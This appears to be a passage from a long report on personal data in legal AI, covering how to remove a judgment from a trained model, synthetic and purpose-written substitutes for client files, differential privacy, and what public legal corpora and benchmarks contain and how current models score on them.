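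The third scenario could let a developer profit from files it had no right to use. An authority could prevent this by ordering the developer to erase the model, but it would have to consider whether retraining or another less drastic measure would be enough. National law may be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian rule that bars the use of data processed in violation of data protection law.

Authorities outside the EU have required companies to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Everalbum was an early case. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms developed with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. In January 2025 South Korea's data protection authority ordered Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model built with data it had received unlawfully from Kakao Pay, another payment company.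 None of these cases involved a language model, and no EU authority appears to have ordered the deletion of one.

### Removing a judgment from a model

National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's candour about how hard it is to remove data from a trained model. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB says that besides blocking leaks of sensitive data, developers should consider removing it from the model in the longer term.

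#### Retraining

Training a new model without Marant's judgment is the surest way to remove the judgment's influence. The laboratory must also delete the old model and all its saved versions, and retrain any other model that learned from the old model's output. If the laboratory fine-tuned an existing model, it only has to repeat the fine-tuning, but this does not remove the judgment's influence if the original developer also trained on it.

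The laboratory could reduce the retraining needed after a deletion request by dividing the judgments into 20 groups of 5,000, fine-tuning a separate model on each group, and combining the models' answers. It would then have to retrain only the model whose group contained the judgment in question. However, each model would learn from less text, which may make the answers worse.

#### Approximate unlearning

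Approximate unlearning changes the parameters of the existing model. In one common method, the developer adjusts them to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, while continuing to train on other text so the model keeps its general abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but nobody can be sure the information is gone.

The best comparison is a model trained from the start without the judgment. The two models should give the judgment similar probabilities and do equally well on other cases. An unusually low probability would also be a problem, because it could reveal that someone had asked for the text's removal. Testers should also ask about Marant in different words and check whether a little further training brings the facts back. *Hubble* is useful for these tests because it includes matching models trained with and without the inserted texts and records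 how often each text appeared.

According to the EDPB's draft, unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can guarantee that specific data is deleted. Until then, the laboratory can use unlearning to reduce the risk, but should not tell Marant that it has erased the judgment from the model.

#### Output filters

A filter checks the model's answers and blocks any that mention Marant. The developer can add one within hours, but it does not change the model's parameters. The EDPB recognises that such measures can make data harder to obtain through queries without making it harder to extract directly from the model. A filter is therefore almost useless once the developer has published the model.

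A filter that blocks the name "Ilse Marant" would still let through "the pharmacist at Torvik hospital" and might block answers about someone else with the same name. The developer also has to keep the name to run the filter, even though the person asked for it to be deleted.

#### A removable datastore

Another solution is to keep the judgments out of the parameters from the start. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained a small model on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and kept riskier text in a separate datastore. Their better method records every token in the datastore together with a numerical description of the text before it. When the model predicts the next token, the system looks for similar passages and sees what followed them. It then combines the two predictions, with a fixed weight λ between 0 and 1:

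P(next token) = λ × P(model) + (1 − λ) × P(datastore)

If Marant's judgment has 5,000 tokens, the laboratory deletes about 5,000 entries, and the judgment can no longer influence any prediction.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On eight kinds of text that differed from the training data, the datastore reduced SILO's average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, scored 11.3, so the datastore closed about 90% of the gap. On Enron emails, which resemble parts of a client file, SILO did better than Pythia, scoring 5.9 against 6.9.

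Min and colleagues also tested deletion with the seven Harry Potter books. With the other six books in the datastore, the model's average perplexity on the remaining book was 12.9. After they removed the six, it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 without any datastore.

The method makes the model considerably slower. A faster version, which adds retrieved passages to the prompt as many legal research tools do, closed only 27% of the gap. Today's models are far larger than SILO, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and probably use such passages better, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to how well a current system would perform.

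The datastore still contains the full judgment until the laboratory deletes it, so the laboratory needs a legal ground under the GDPR for keeping it, and the system may quote it word for word. SILO chose its training text to reduce copyright risk, not to protect privacy. That text includes millions of American court decisions, and the researchers did not filter out personal details. To protect people like Marant, the laboratory would have to train the model on statutes and other text without personal data, and put the judgments in the datastore.

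## Replacing authentic documents with synthetic or purpose-written text

A dataset about invented people would avoid most of the duties described so far, because a fictional claimant has no health data to protect and cannot object to data processing. Developers already train and test models on such text. Language models generate some of it from scratch and some from real records. Other substitutes are law exams, tasks that lawyers write for the purpose, and real blank forms filled with false details.

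*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) divides synthetic data into three kinds. Transformed data are altered versions of real data, such as patients' ages shifted at random. Augmented data add invented cases to a real collection to fill its gaps. Simulated data come almost entirely from assumptions about how the world works. The paper argues that the quality of those assumptions matters at least as much as the amount of real data. Simulation works well for the board game Go because its rules are complete, whereas a statute gives the rules for a custody dispute but not what the parents write to each other.

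### Text generated from nothing

In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far, a collection of 1.4 million invented records built without any real documents. They took a first name from a US government list and had a language model invent a profile around it, with a nationality, contact details and a life event. The model then proposed document types, situations and formats, the program picked among them at random, and the model wrote a draft.

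Left to itself, a model tends to write generic text. The program therefore revised each draft up to three times, accepting a revision only if its score S exceeded 0.5:

S = α × (another model's preference for the new draft) + β × (change in the collection's diversity)

The weights α and β balance realistic detail against variety.

About 7.6% of the records, or roughly 107,000 documents, concern law and compliance. About 30,000 of these are contracts and agreements, which is more than the example project needs. Seven people who did not know the source of each text judged 113 of 128 synthetic records and 111 of 128 human-written records to be natural and coherent.

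Synthetic legal text can read naturally without being realistic. The synthetic legal records resemble one another much less than the judgments in the Text Anonymization Benchmark do, with an average similarity of 0.35 against 0.67. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage, but judgments of a single court are alike because the judges follow the same structure and apply the same articles, and a legal model has to learn those patterns. The program also drew ages and income classes evenly at random and removed profiles of people under 18. It instructed the model to avoid the 15th of the month, so anyone studying deadlines in these records would find an artificial gap.

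The collection works better for the narrower purpose of training models to remove chosen details from a text and keep the rest. Kim and colleagues used it to train a small model for this task. The model processed 72.5% of the records in their standard test without a mistake, compared with 70.3% for OpenAI's much larger o3, though both failed on most of a harder set. The dataset's terms allow only non-commercial research and evaluation, so a company could not use it to develop a commercial product.

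### Real forms with invented facts

Joshi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *RealDocBench*, tested how accurately software reads 581 mortgage, finance, shipping and medical documents. Most are real and came from public archives. For some medical and tax documents they had no real examples that they could publish, so they filled in real blank forms:

1. A model lists the fields on the form and works out how people normally complete it.
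2. It invents several people with consistent names, dates and medical or financial details.
3. A program types the details into the form, or an image model adds them as handwriting and stamps.
4. Another model compares the result with the blank form and rejects pages where the printed text has changed.

The builder chooses what to write in each field and so knows the correct answers in advance, which saves much of the cost of expert labelling. The method would suit court claim forms, legal aid applications and standard leases, where the layout is public and only the entries are private.

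Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their forms may lack the odd handwriting and data-entry mistakes of real ones. Real tenants also cross out clauses, or write "see attached" where the rent should be. (The researchers work for Extend, whose own product came first in the test.)

### Exam questions and tasks written by lawyers

A law exam tests whether a model knows a rule and can apply it, without involving a real client. The exam includes all the relevant facts and few irrelevant ones, whereas a lawyer with a real file must first find the relevant facts among hundreds of pages.

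Developers can now generate exam questions automatically from legal documents, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did for *LegalOne*, a family of Chinese legal models. Each multiple-choice question had 16 options, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for four options. Because the questions come from real documents, they can still contain personal facts.

Lawyers can write more realistic tasks, such as a bundle of invented emails with an instruction to advise the employer. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks from about 40 contributors, but many of these reuse existing datasets such as CUAD. At four hours per file and the $500 an hour that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for CUAD, writing 5,000 entirely new files would cost $10 million, while a test set of 200 would cost $400,000.

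Lawyers also draw on their own cases when they write. If A. Weiss turned Ilse Marant's case into an exercise about a hospital's only pharmacist, changing Marant's name would not protect her, because her job could still identify her. Weiss might also violate professional secrecy.

### Text generated from real records

Li and colleagues used synthetic text at several stages of training. They had a model paraphrase legal texts and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. They also split recent judgments into facts, reasoning and decision, and had a model work through the cases in steps: establish the facts, identify the issue, find the rule, apply it and conclude. Judges leave out many of these steps because they write for other professionals.

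The added steps may help a model learn, but they are a plausible route to the outcome and may not be the judge's own. They also make deletion harder, because one stage rewrites the reasoning to remove references to the material the model had looked up. If the laboratory did this with Marant's judgment, it would have to trace her facts through paraphrases, questions and explanations that no longer mention their source. Li and colleagues still collected real questions from legal advice websites, because generated questions often lack the vague descriptions and fragmented explanations of real users.

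The experiment using material closest to a client file comes from social work. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) had access to 63,142 private notes about 1,682 clients of an American housing-assistance agency. They released 3,137 synthetic notes about 87 invented clients.

The researchers used a model on their own computers to extract facts from the real notes, such as each client's needs, services and setbacks. They calculated how often these facts occurred and how the facts changed from one note to the next, then used those statistics to generate invented histories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned the histories into prose. As examples of the style, the researchers also sent it some notes from a set of 146 real ones, all with identifying details removed.

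They then trained a simple program to recognise a client's most urgent need and tested it on 6,254 real notes. The score weights rare and common needs equally.

| Training text | Notes | Score | Share of the score with real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 30,216 | 0.528 | 100% |
| Synthetic notes | 1,895 | 0.438 | 83% |
| Notes from a one-line prompt, without real data | 162 | 0.267 | 51% |

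The 83% is impressive for so few notes, but most of the lead over simple prompting seems to come from quantity. When Lin and colleagues used 162 notes of each kind, the shares were 56% and 51%. The test may also favour the synthetic text, because a model labelled the real notes and the facts it extracted shaped the synthetic ones. A check against 250 labels assigned by a person gave a similar share, 84%.

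The synthetic notes covered far less of the variety in clients' lives than real notes did. Only 4.3% of real clients with several notes had a close synthetic counterpart, whereas an equally small random sample of real clients covered 18.6% of the rest. The synthetic notes included no email threads, which made up about 9% of the real notes, and the method did not reproduce typing errors well. All eight social workers who reviewed the material would use it to train staff, but none would use it for decisions about real clients.

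### When synthetic text is still personal data

Text generated from scratch is rarely personal data, but a model might reproduce details of a real person from its training data. Kim and colleagues looked for real people behind 100 of their generated profiles. Three seemed to match someone's name, sex and nationality, but the ages and contact details were wrong. A search on another 1,000 profiles found no matches.

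Synthetic text derived from real files may still reveal personal information. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation mention that someone might use synthetic data to learn something new about a particular person. Suppose a synthetic file describes a pharmacist in a small town who lost her job after eleven weeks of sick leave and had refused a settlement. A former colleague could recognise Marant and learn about the settlement, even though the name and the town are false.

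Someone may also be able to infer that a person's file went into the collection. The EDPB's example is a dataset that reveals who belongs to a rowing club. A person's presence in a law firm's insolvency files would reveal something much more damaging. A coincidental match is less of a problem because, under the draft, an inference does not count if people can only guess whose details it got right.

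The danger is greatest for unusual people. Cofone and colleagues warn that generating extra cases for a small minority may produce profiles too close to the few real ones. If a firm has handled three disputes over deaf employees, 50 synthetic disputes based on them may all be recognisable as one of those three. Cofone and colleagues add that even perfectly anonymous data can harm people by supporting intrusive conclusions about a group.

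Generating the text also counts as processing the originals. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymisation needs a legal ground, and it also needs an exception if the data include health data or other special categories. The controller cannot presume that the earlier ground and exception still apply unless the anonymisation is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purpose. The legal-claims exception that covered Marant's medical report would therefore not cover turning it into training data, and the laboratory would again depend on the research exception.

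### What differential privacy guarantees

The EDPB's suggestion of comparing results with and without one person's data would require 5,000 repetitions for 5,000 clients. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit that holds for all of them at once. Let M be the process that turns real files into a model or a synthetic dataset, and let D and D′ be two collections that differ in one record. The process is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

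P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Marant's record as without it. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the firm had used her record could become at most 73% sure after seeing the synthetic files. With ε = 8, the guarantee offers almost no protection, because the outsider could become up to 99.97% sure.

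In a common method, the training program calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, caps the size of each change, and adds random noise to their sum. The builder can then generate any amount of text from the model without weakening the privacy guarantee.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If each document is a record with ε = 1 and the hospital's manager appears in 12 documents, the limit for the manager's data as a whole is e¹², or about 163,000, instead of 2.7. Treating each client file as one record would protect Marant if she appears in only one, but not a manager whom several employees have sued. The EDPB uses "record" for everything in a dataset known to relate to the same person, which is the right unit here. To apply it, the builder must find every mention of each person across all the files and limit the combined influence of those mentions,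 but software that misses mentions when removing names will also miss them in this step.

Differential privacy does not hide general patterns, such as how often employees settle after sick leave. It also does not protect a secret that appears in many people's files, such as a client company's plan to close a factory. It covers only the outputs of the protected process, so sending real notes to an outside model as examples of style, as Lin and colleagues did, would bypass it.

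According to Cofone and colleagues, privacy techniques that add noise reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data. In a legal dataset, those groups are the unusual disputes, where lawyers may most need help.

### Training without pooling the files

Law firms could also keep their authentic files and share only what a model learns from them. In federated training, each firm trains a copy of the same model on its own computers and sends the changed parameters to a coordinator, who averages them and returns the updated model for another round. *FedLegal* (Zhang et al., 2023) tested this approach on five legal language tasks with data from Chinese courts and found that real differences between the participants' data made training harder. Law firms' data differ at least as much, since one firm may handle only dismissals and another only mergers. Each firm would still need a legal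 ground for the training. Firms would probably also have to add differential privacy, because the parameters may reveal parts of the files and the finished model could memorise a client's story.

### What the substitutes reproduce and lose

| Substitute | Reproduces | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text from nothing | Fluent wording, many document types | How often things happen, the habits of real courts and firms |
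| Filled forms | The exact layout, with known answers | Crossings-out, mistakes, attachments |
| Exam questions | Legal rules and their application | The search for relevant facts |
| Lawyers' tasks | Realistic instructions and professional judgement | Quantity, and surprises the author did not plan |
| Text from real records | Common problems and the usual order of events | Rare histories, messy correspondence |

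Synthetic text therefore seems good enough for building software, practising a known task or training a tool to find personal details. A synthetic test is much weaker evidence that a tool works on real files, because it can contain only the difficulties that its builder modelled. If a tool overlooks settlement offers in long email threads, a test set without such threads will not reveal the fault.

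A builder can measure such losses while keeping the originals private, as Lin and colleagues did by publishing scores instead of notes. They also checked for copying and found that 13 of the 210,039 different ten-token sequences in the synthetic notes appeared in the real ones, all of them stock phrases. They also tested whether the real notes used as style examples were unusually close to the synthetic ones. The scores were 0.48 for the facts and 0.53 for the wording, where 0.5 is pure chance.

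That last test offers limited reassurance because it covered only the style examples, not the other clients whose histories shaped the statistics. Its score is also an average, so if GPT-5.2 had closely retold one of the 127 examples in the wording test, the score would have risen by only about 0.004. Lin and colleagues treat their checks as screening and claim no formal guarantee.

### The 5,000 client files

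If a large law firm held all 5,000 files and agreed to work with the laboratory, the whole process, including the model that writes the prose, would have to run on the firm's own computers. The same would apply to training on the originals.

1. The firm sets aside 1,000 files for testing and keeps related disputes together, so that no client appears on both sides.
2. It generates synthetic files from the other 4,000, with differential privacy for each person if the text remains usable.
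3. It trains one copy of the summarising tool on the 4,000 real files and another on the synthetic ones, then tests both on the 1,000.
4. It compares the results for each type of dispute and document, including email threads, and checks how many real files have a close synthetic counterpart.
5. Its lawyers search the synthetic files for clients they recognise, starting with the most unusual cases, while software looks for copied passages.
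6. Only the scores and counts leave the firm.

The laboratory should set the passing scores before it tests the synthetic files. It might require them to reach 90% of the real files' score overall and 75% for every type of dispute. A result like the 83% for the case notes would fail, though the files might still be useful for developing software before a final test on real ones. If the synthetic files pass but the firm cannot rule out that someone would recognise a client, the laboratory should treat them as personal data and offer access only on application.

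The Californian company has a harder task, because its product is unlikely to qualify for the research exception. It could generate training files from scratch, use public forms and pay lawyers to write 200 test files. It would still need a law firm that can lawfully test the finished tool on real files.

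## What the shortage does to legal AI models and benchmarks

A developer can now download tens of billions of words of legal text, but almost none of it comes from lawyers' files. Most benchmarks for legal models also contain almost nothing from those files. A high score is usually evidence that a model handles judgments, statutes, published contracts or exam questions well, but much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of a lawyer's work.

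### What the public collections contain

Henderson and colleagues compiled *Pile of Law* from 35 sources. *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) combines that collection with EU documents, legal pages from a general web crawl, and 112 gigabytes of judgments and statutes from national sources. *common-pile/caselaw_access_project* (Willison, 2025) describes a more recent training set of 6.7 million American cases.

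Test collections are much smaller. *LexGLUE*, by Chalkidis and colleagues, reuses seven English datasets. *LegalBench*, by Guha and colleagues, takes its tasks from 36 sources, and *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses 74 questions from Brazilian exams for judges. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has released a Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model reads a folder of files and produces finished documents. Harvey keeps 120 of the tasks private, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports scores on them.

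In the table, private practice documents are advice, drafts, correspondence and other papers from client files.

| Collection | Size | Language | Judgments | Statutes and rules | Public contracts | Exams | Private practice documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pile of Law* | 256 GB | English | 42% | 6% | 23% | Under 1% | None |
| *MultiLegalPile*, national sources | 112 GB | 14 languages | 69% | 31% | None | None | None |
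| Common Pile case law | 6.7 million cases | English | 100% | None | None | None | None |
| Material Contracts Corpus | 1.04 million contracts | English | None | None | 100% | None | None |
| *LexGLUE* | 226,000 items | English | 32% | 29% | 40% | None | None |
| *LegalBench* | 162 tasks | English | Some | Some | Many | Some exam-style questions | None |
| *Magis-Bench* | 74 questions | Portuguese | None | None | None | 100% | None |
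| Harvey's private tasks | 120 tasks | English | None | None | None | None | Imitations, probably |

The percentages for *Pile of Law* and *MultiLegalPile* are shares of words, while those for *LexGLUE* are shares of items, which range from single sentences to whole laws. Another 24% of *Pile of Law* is court filings, such as lawyers' briefs and evidence, and the remaining 5% is mostly congressional hearings and government reports. Harvey's documents are probably imitations, because anyone can open the files in its public example tasks, and confidential papers couldn't be shared that way.

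*Pile of Law* has grown since 2022. If its proportions have stayed the same, it and the national sources in *MultiLegalPile* together contain about 68 billion words. About 52% are judgments, 15% statutes and rules, 15% public contracts and 15% court filings. Exam material makes up well under 1%, and no source supplies client files. Niklaus and colleagues point out that contracts, which may make up most of the world's legal text, account for less than 10% of the full *MultiLegalPile*.

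In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues wrote that "legal restrictions currently inhibit the creation of more datasets". They blamed copyright and trade secrets for the shortage of contracts, and bureaucratic inertia, outdated technology and concerns about data protection for the shortage of judgments. Much has changed since then for documents that must be published, as the large collections of EDGAR contracts and French judgments show. Legal restrictions, mainly professional secrecy, still inhibit the creation of datasets from client files.

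### A few countries and their higher courts

Although *MultiLegalPile* covers 17 jurisdictions, the United States and Brazil supply at least half of its words. The *Pile of Law* dataset, which is 99% American, makes up 40% of the total, and Brazilian judgments make up another 12%. Copyright terms and database licences explain part of this imbalance. Henderson and colleagues mention that BAILII, a free database of British and Irish judgments, forbids users to store copies.

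Contract data is even more concentrated. *Legal-Tech Open Diaries* (2022) found no public contracts in any language but English, so it used machine translations of American ones. A model trained on German translations could learn the wording of German contracts along with terms that German law does not allow.

Adding legal text in a neglected language can help a lot, at least with small models. Niklaus and colleagues trained 24 models, each on the legal text they had in one language. On a multilingual legal test, the Dutch model scored almost 20 points higher than the general model it started from, although their collection contains only 810 million words of Dutch.

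More text from a country does not always help. On a test with Brazilian judgments, the best legal model scored 72.4 and the best general model scored 63.5. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that the many Brazilian judgments in the training data may explain this, but the legal model's ability to read much longer passages seems a better explanation. Two other models trained on the same collection scored only 62.5 and 63.3.

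Many of the judgments also come from top courts. The Czech ones in *MultiLegalPile* are all from the country's three highest courts, and *LexGLUE* has separate datasets for the US Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights. These courts mostly hear cases in which a lower court has already settled the facts, so their judgments give a model few examples of a judge deciding which witness is telling the truth. It is unclear how much this affects a model's performance.

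### Little text from advice, negotiation or settlement

The court filings in *Pile of Law* are the closest these collections come to a lawyer's working papers. They contain the arguments a lawyer chose to make in public, but not the advice to settle, the rejected drafts or the weak points the lawyer hoped the other side would miss. Similarly, a contract on EDGAR records the terms the parties agreed on, but not how they reached them, for example which party gave way on the notice period.

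Web text does not fill this gap. Niklaus and colleagues found legal pages in a web crawl by searching for citations such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8". This method was quick and fairly accurate, but it would probably miss an email offering Marant three months' pay to drop her claim, because such an email would probably not cite any law.

Benchmarks have the same limits. *LegalBench*, by Guha and colleagues, divides legal reasoning into six types: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it, reaching a conclusion, interpreting a text and understanding an argument's rhetoric. Negotiation is not among them. The benchmark also includes only questions with an objectively correct answer, which rules out asking whether Marant should accept the three months' pay. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, describes the benchmark as a sign of how hard it is to list every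 task that measures legal reasoning.

*PLawBench* (2026) comes closer to practice. It adapts tasks from actual cases and deliberately adds vague questions and emotional stories and leaves out facts. This tests whether a model notices that a client has left something out, though the omissions were designed for the test rather than made by real clients.

Training on few contracts may also make models worse at contract tasks. Niklaus and colleagues suggest this as one reason their English legal models outperformed general ones in tests with judgments but not with contracts. The models in the table are similar in size, and scores run from 0 to 100.

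| Model | Main training text | Human rights violations | Unfair terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | General text | 59.0 | 79.2 |
| Niklaus and colleagues' English model | Mostly judgments, with some contracts | 65.2 | 78.7 |
| Legal-BERT | Statutes, judgments and contracts | 64.0 | 83.0 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | American judgments only | 62.9 | 82.3 |

Legal-BERT's result supports the shortage of contracts as an explanation, but the shortage cannot be the whole reason, because CaseLaw-BERT did almost as well on terms of service without training on any contracts.

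### Tests that models may already have seen

A benchmark score is misleading if the model's training data included the test, a problem called contamination. Legal benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because benchmark builders and model developers draw on the same few public sources.

*LexGLUE*'s *CaseHOLD* questions show how this can happen. Each question gives a passage from an American judgment with a short summary of an earlier ruling removed, and the model must choose the missing summary from five options. The passages come from Harvard's collection of judgments, which is also part of the training set that Willison describes. The Comma language models were trained on that set, so their training data may include the passages with the answers in place.

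The human rights test has a similar weakness. The task is to predict which rights the state violated from the facts of a case, but the full judgment also contains the answer. *Pile of Law* contains judgments from that court, so the gain from 59.0 to 65.2 in the table might partly reflect text already in the model's training data. The newest cases in this test date from 2019, long before developers trained any current model.

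Test questions built from judgments can also contain the answer. To separate the facts from the outcome, researchers often look for standard phrases that begin each part of a judgment. Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, found errors in these phrases in about 10% of the case documents they analysed. If a program misses the phrase that introduces the decision, it may leave the outcome in the text the model reads.

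A model does not necessarily memorise a text in its training data, and no one can calculate from these overlaps how much they raise scores. Recent questions reduce this problem for a while. The exams in *Magis-Bench* date from 2023 to 2025, but a 2026 model's training data could include them and the official marking schemes. Private questions stay useful longer, though the companies that run the tested models still receive them.

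### Testing for bias without names

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether its model predicts worse outcomes for tenants with Turkish surnames. If it has replaced every surname with "Person 1", it cannot compare the groups directly. It could guess each tenant's background from the remaining text, but wrong guesses would hide part of any difference. If the two groups are equally large and a share e of the guesses is wrong in each, then

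measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If 20% of the guesses are wrong, a true gap of ten percentage points looks like six. The laboratory would need nearly three times as many cases to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

There is little direct evidence of how much masking has weakened real bias studies, but a related problem is documented. Removing every name from an American judgment would also remove the names of earlier cases, such as *Brown*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools, so readers could no longer tell which civil rights precedent the judge was discussing. Henderson and colleagues left the names in partly for this reason.

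The laboratory can still use masked text for one kind of test, in which it puts a Turkish surname into a judgment, then a German one, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Consistent placeholders make this easier. But the test cannot show whether the original courts treated Turkish tenants worse, or whether the model makes more mistakes on the kinds of disputes those tenants have.

### How current models score

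The best models now do well on short questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first of 151 models on *LegalBench*, with 88.56%. Exams for judges were harder. In *Magis-Bench*, published in May 2026, none of the 23 models reached 70% of the maximum score. Four AI models marked the answers using the official schemes and ranked the 23 models almost identically, but human examiners might have marked differently.

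On Harvey's private tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score in Vals AI's results of 19 November 2026, at 27.08%. Its work met 96.30% of the individual criteria, but a task counts as complete only if the work meets all of them. If errors were independent, a model that met each criterion with a probability of 0.963 would complete a task with n criteria with probability

P(complete) = 0.963ⁿ

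For 35 criteria, this is about 27%. The higher figure is more relevant to a lawyer who will check and correct the draft, and the lower one to a client who plans to use it unchecked. The leaderboard includes no human scores, so neither figure can be used to compare the model with a lawyer.

The scoring rules also affect which model comes out ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* ran a separate test on 120 private Harvey tasks and gave no credit for work with a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on an important point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but scored 8.9% because it made 1.68 such statements per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria but made 0.06 such statements per task, and its score of 15.0% was the second best. GPT-6.2 Astra came twelfth in Vals AI's version, which had no such check.

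Small differences between models mean little with only 120 tasks. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is roughly

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which is about four percentage points for a score of 27%. Meta's Muse Ember, second in Vals AI's ranking with 25%, may therefore be just as good as Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' test has five tasks for each of 24 practice areas, so a single task can change a model's result in an area by 20 points. Chalkidis and colleagues excluded very small datasets from *LexGLUE* partly because small test sets give unstable results. Newer benchmarks accept this problem because realistic tasks with detailed marking criteria take experts a long time to write.

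No published study appears to compare models' scores on a public legal benchmark with their performance on real client matters. The best available comparison is between two benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 came first on *LegalBench* with a score of 88.56%. It also came first when Artificial Analysis launched an earlier version of its Harvey test, but completed only 14.2% of the tasks. The *LegalBench* ranking was therefore useful for identifying a strong model, but the score was almost no guide to how often the model could finish a whole piece of work. Contamination may explain some of the difference, but the length of the Harvey tasks and their all-or-nothing marking probably explain much more.

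### Private files and private tests

A law firm or software vendor with its own archive can test a model on documents that outsiders will never see, and may be able to train on them if secrecy and data protection law allow it. This could be an advantage, but outsiders have almost no way to measure it.

In Artificial Analysis' results, the best model was OpenAI's specialised Astra for Law 6.2. It scored 20.8% and completed about seven more tasks than the general GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has set up a business line for the legal industry, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*. The model's lead could come from private legal text, from what appears to be a built-in legal search index, or from chance. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses types and quantities of training data, which is too general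 to show whether a specialised version learned from a particular firm's files.

Vendors' own scores are even harder to interpret. *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Lawyer, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on a test of professional work, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers 55 fields, including law, so the overall score is weak evidence about legal work.

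In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues complained that legal technology companies issued many press releases about their systems, but almost nobody tested the systems independently. Testing by Vals AI and Artificial Analysis is a clear improvement, but both depend on Harvey for the questions. For the latest version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Researchers could have found such mistakes sooner in a public test, but publishing the tasks would have let developers train their models on them.

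A vendor could keep its files private and still show that they improve its model. It could train one version of the model with the files and one without, then let an outside tester compare them on tasks the vendor has not seen.

### Do general models need more legal text?

The shortage arguably hardly matters for training, because large general models learn to read and reason from other text. *LegalBench* offers some support for this, since a general model leads it. The web also contains a lot of legal text. Only about one page in a thousand in Niklaus and colleagues' web crawl was legal, but those pages came to 106 gigabytes.

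Specialised legal training brought only modest gains to the largest models tested. On *LexGLUE*, the large English legal model scored 72.7 and a general model 70.9. On the multilingual test, a legal model scored 59.5 and a general model 59.3. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results do not show how much a frontier model would gain.

A Korean study seems to support specialisation. In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 11 billion parameters on Korean law, using tasks that lawyers and other legal professionals helped write. They compared it with four general models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The legal model answered 65% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 45% for the best general model. Its wording also overlapped more with the reference answers, with an average score of 41.1 against 30.6.

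The advantage nearly disappeared when GPT-4o graded the written answers for quality. The legal model averaged 7.87 and the best general model 7.80, and the legal model came first in only one of the five written tasks, drafting petitions. The test questions came from the same collections as the training examples, so some of the legal model's closer wording may reflect a familiar style. Jang and colleagues did not include any frontier model in the comparison. They found that adding general text to the training data improved results on legal tasks, which suggests that legal text alone would not have been enough.

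The argument that general models need little legal text therefore seems mostly right for widely published law in major languages. It is weaker for small countries and for unpublished local practices, such as what a court in Nancy usually awards for eleven weeks of sick leave.

The shortage harms evaluation more than training. A model can learn to summarise from news articles and apply that skill to a client file, but a tester who has only news articles cannot find out whether it succeeded. Testing also needs far fewer documents than training, so if a law firm could lawfully share 200 real files, they would probably be more useful for testing models than for adding to the billions of words that models already learn from.

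### How to judge a benchmark

Suppose the Californian company advertises that its tool "summarises French employment files as accurately as a junior lawyer" and cites a benchmark score. A buyer could check the claim as follows:

1. **Compare the test with the claim.** The buyer should open several test items and check the country, the language, the type of document and its length. *LegalBench*'s English questions could not support this claim, however high the score.
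2. **Find out who decided the right answers.** *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) separates tasks in which a model makes a decision, such as choosing between options, from those in which it writes text. Summaries belong to the second kind and need reference answers or detailed criteria, preferably from lawyers who know French employment law.
3. **Ask whether the model could have seen the test.** A private test, or one newer than the model's training data, is better evidence than a public test from 2021.
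4. **Read the scoring rule.** A summary that meets 96% of the criteria may still omit the deadline for an appeal. The buyer should ask how the test treats invented facts and serious omissions.
5. **Calculate the margin of error.** If the tool gets 80 of 100 summaries right, the standard error is four percentage points, so a lead of three points over a competitor proves little.
6. **Look for the human comparison.** The company can claim to match a junior lawyer only if junior lawyers summarised the same files and the markers did not know which summaries were theirs.
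7. **Repeat the test on real work.** If its duties to clients allow it, the buyer could run the tool on 50 of its own closed files, on a system it controls, and have lawyers mark the results. With so few files, the test could reveal a serious weakness but not a small difference between two tools.
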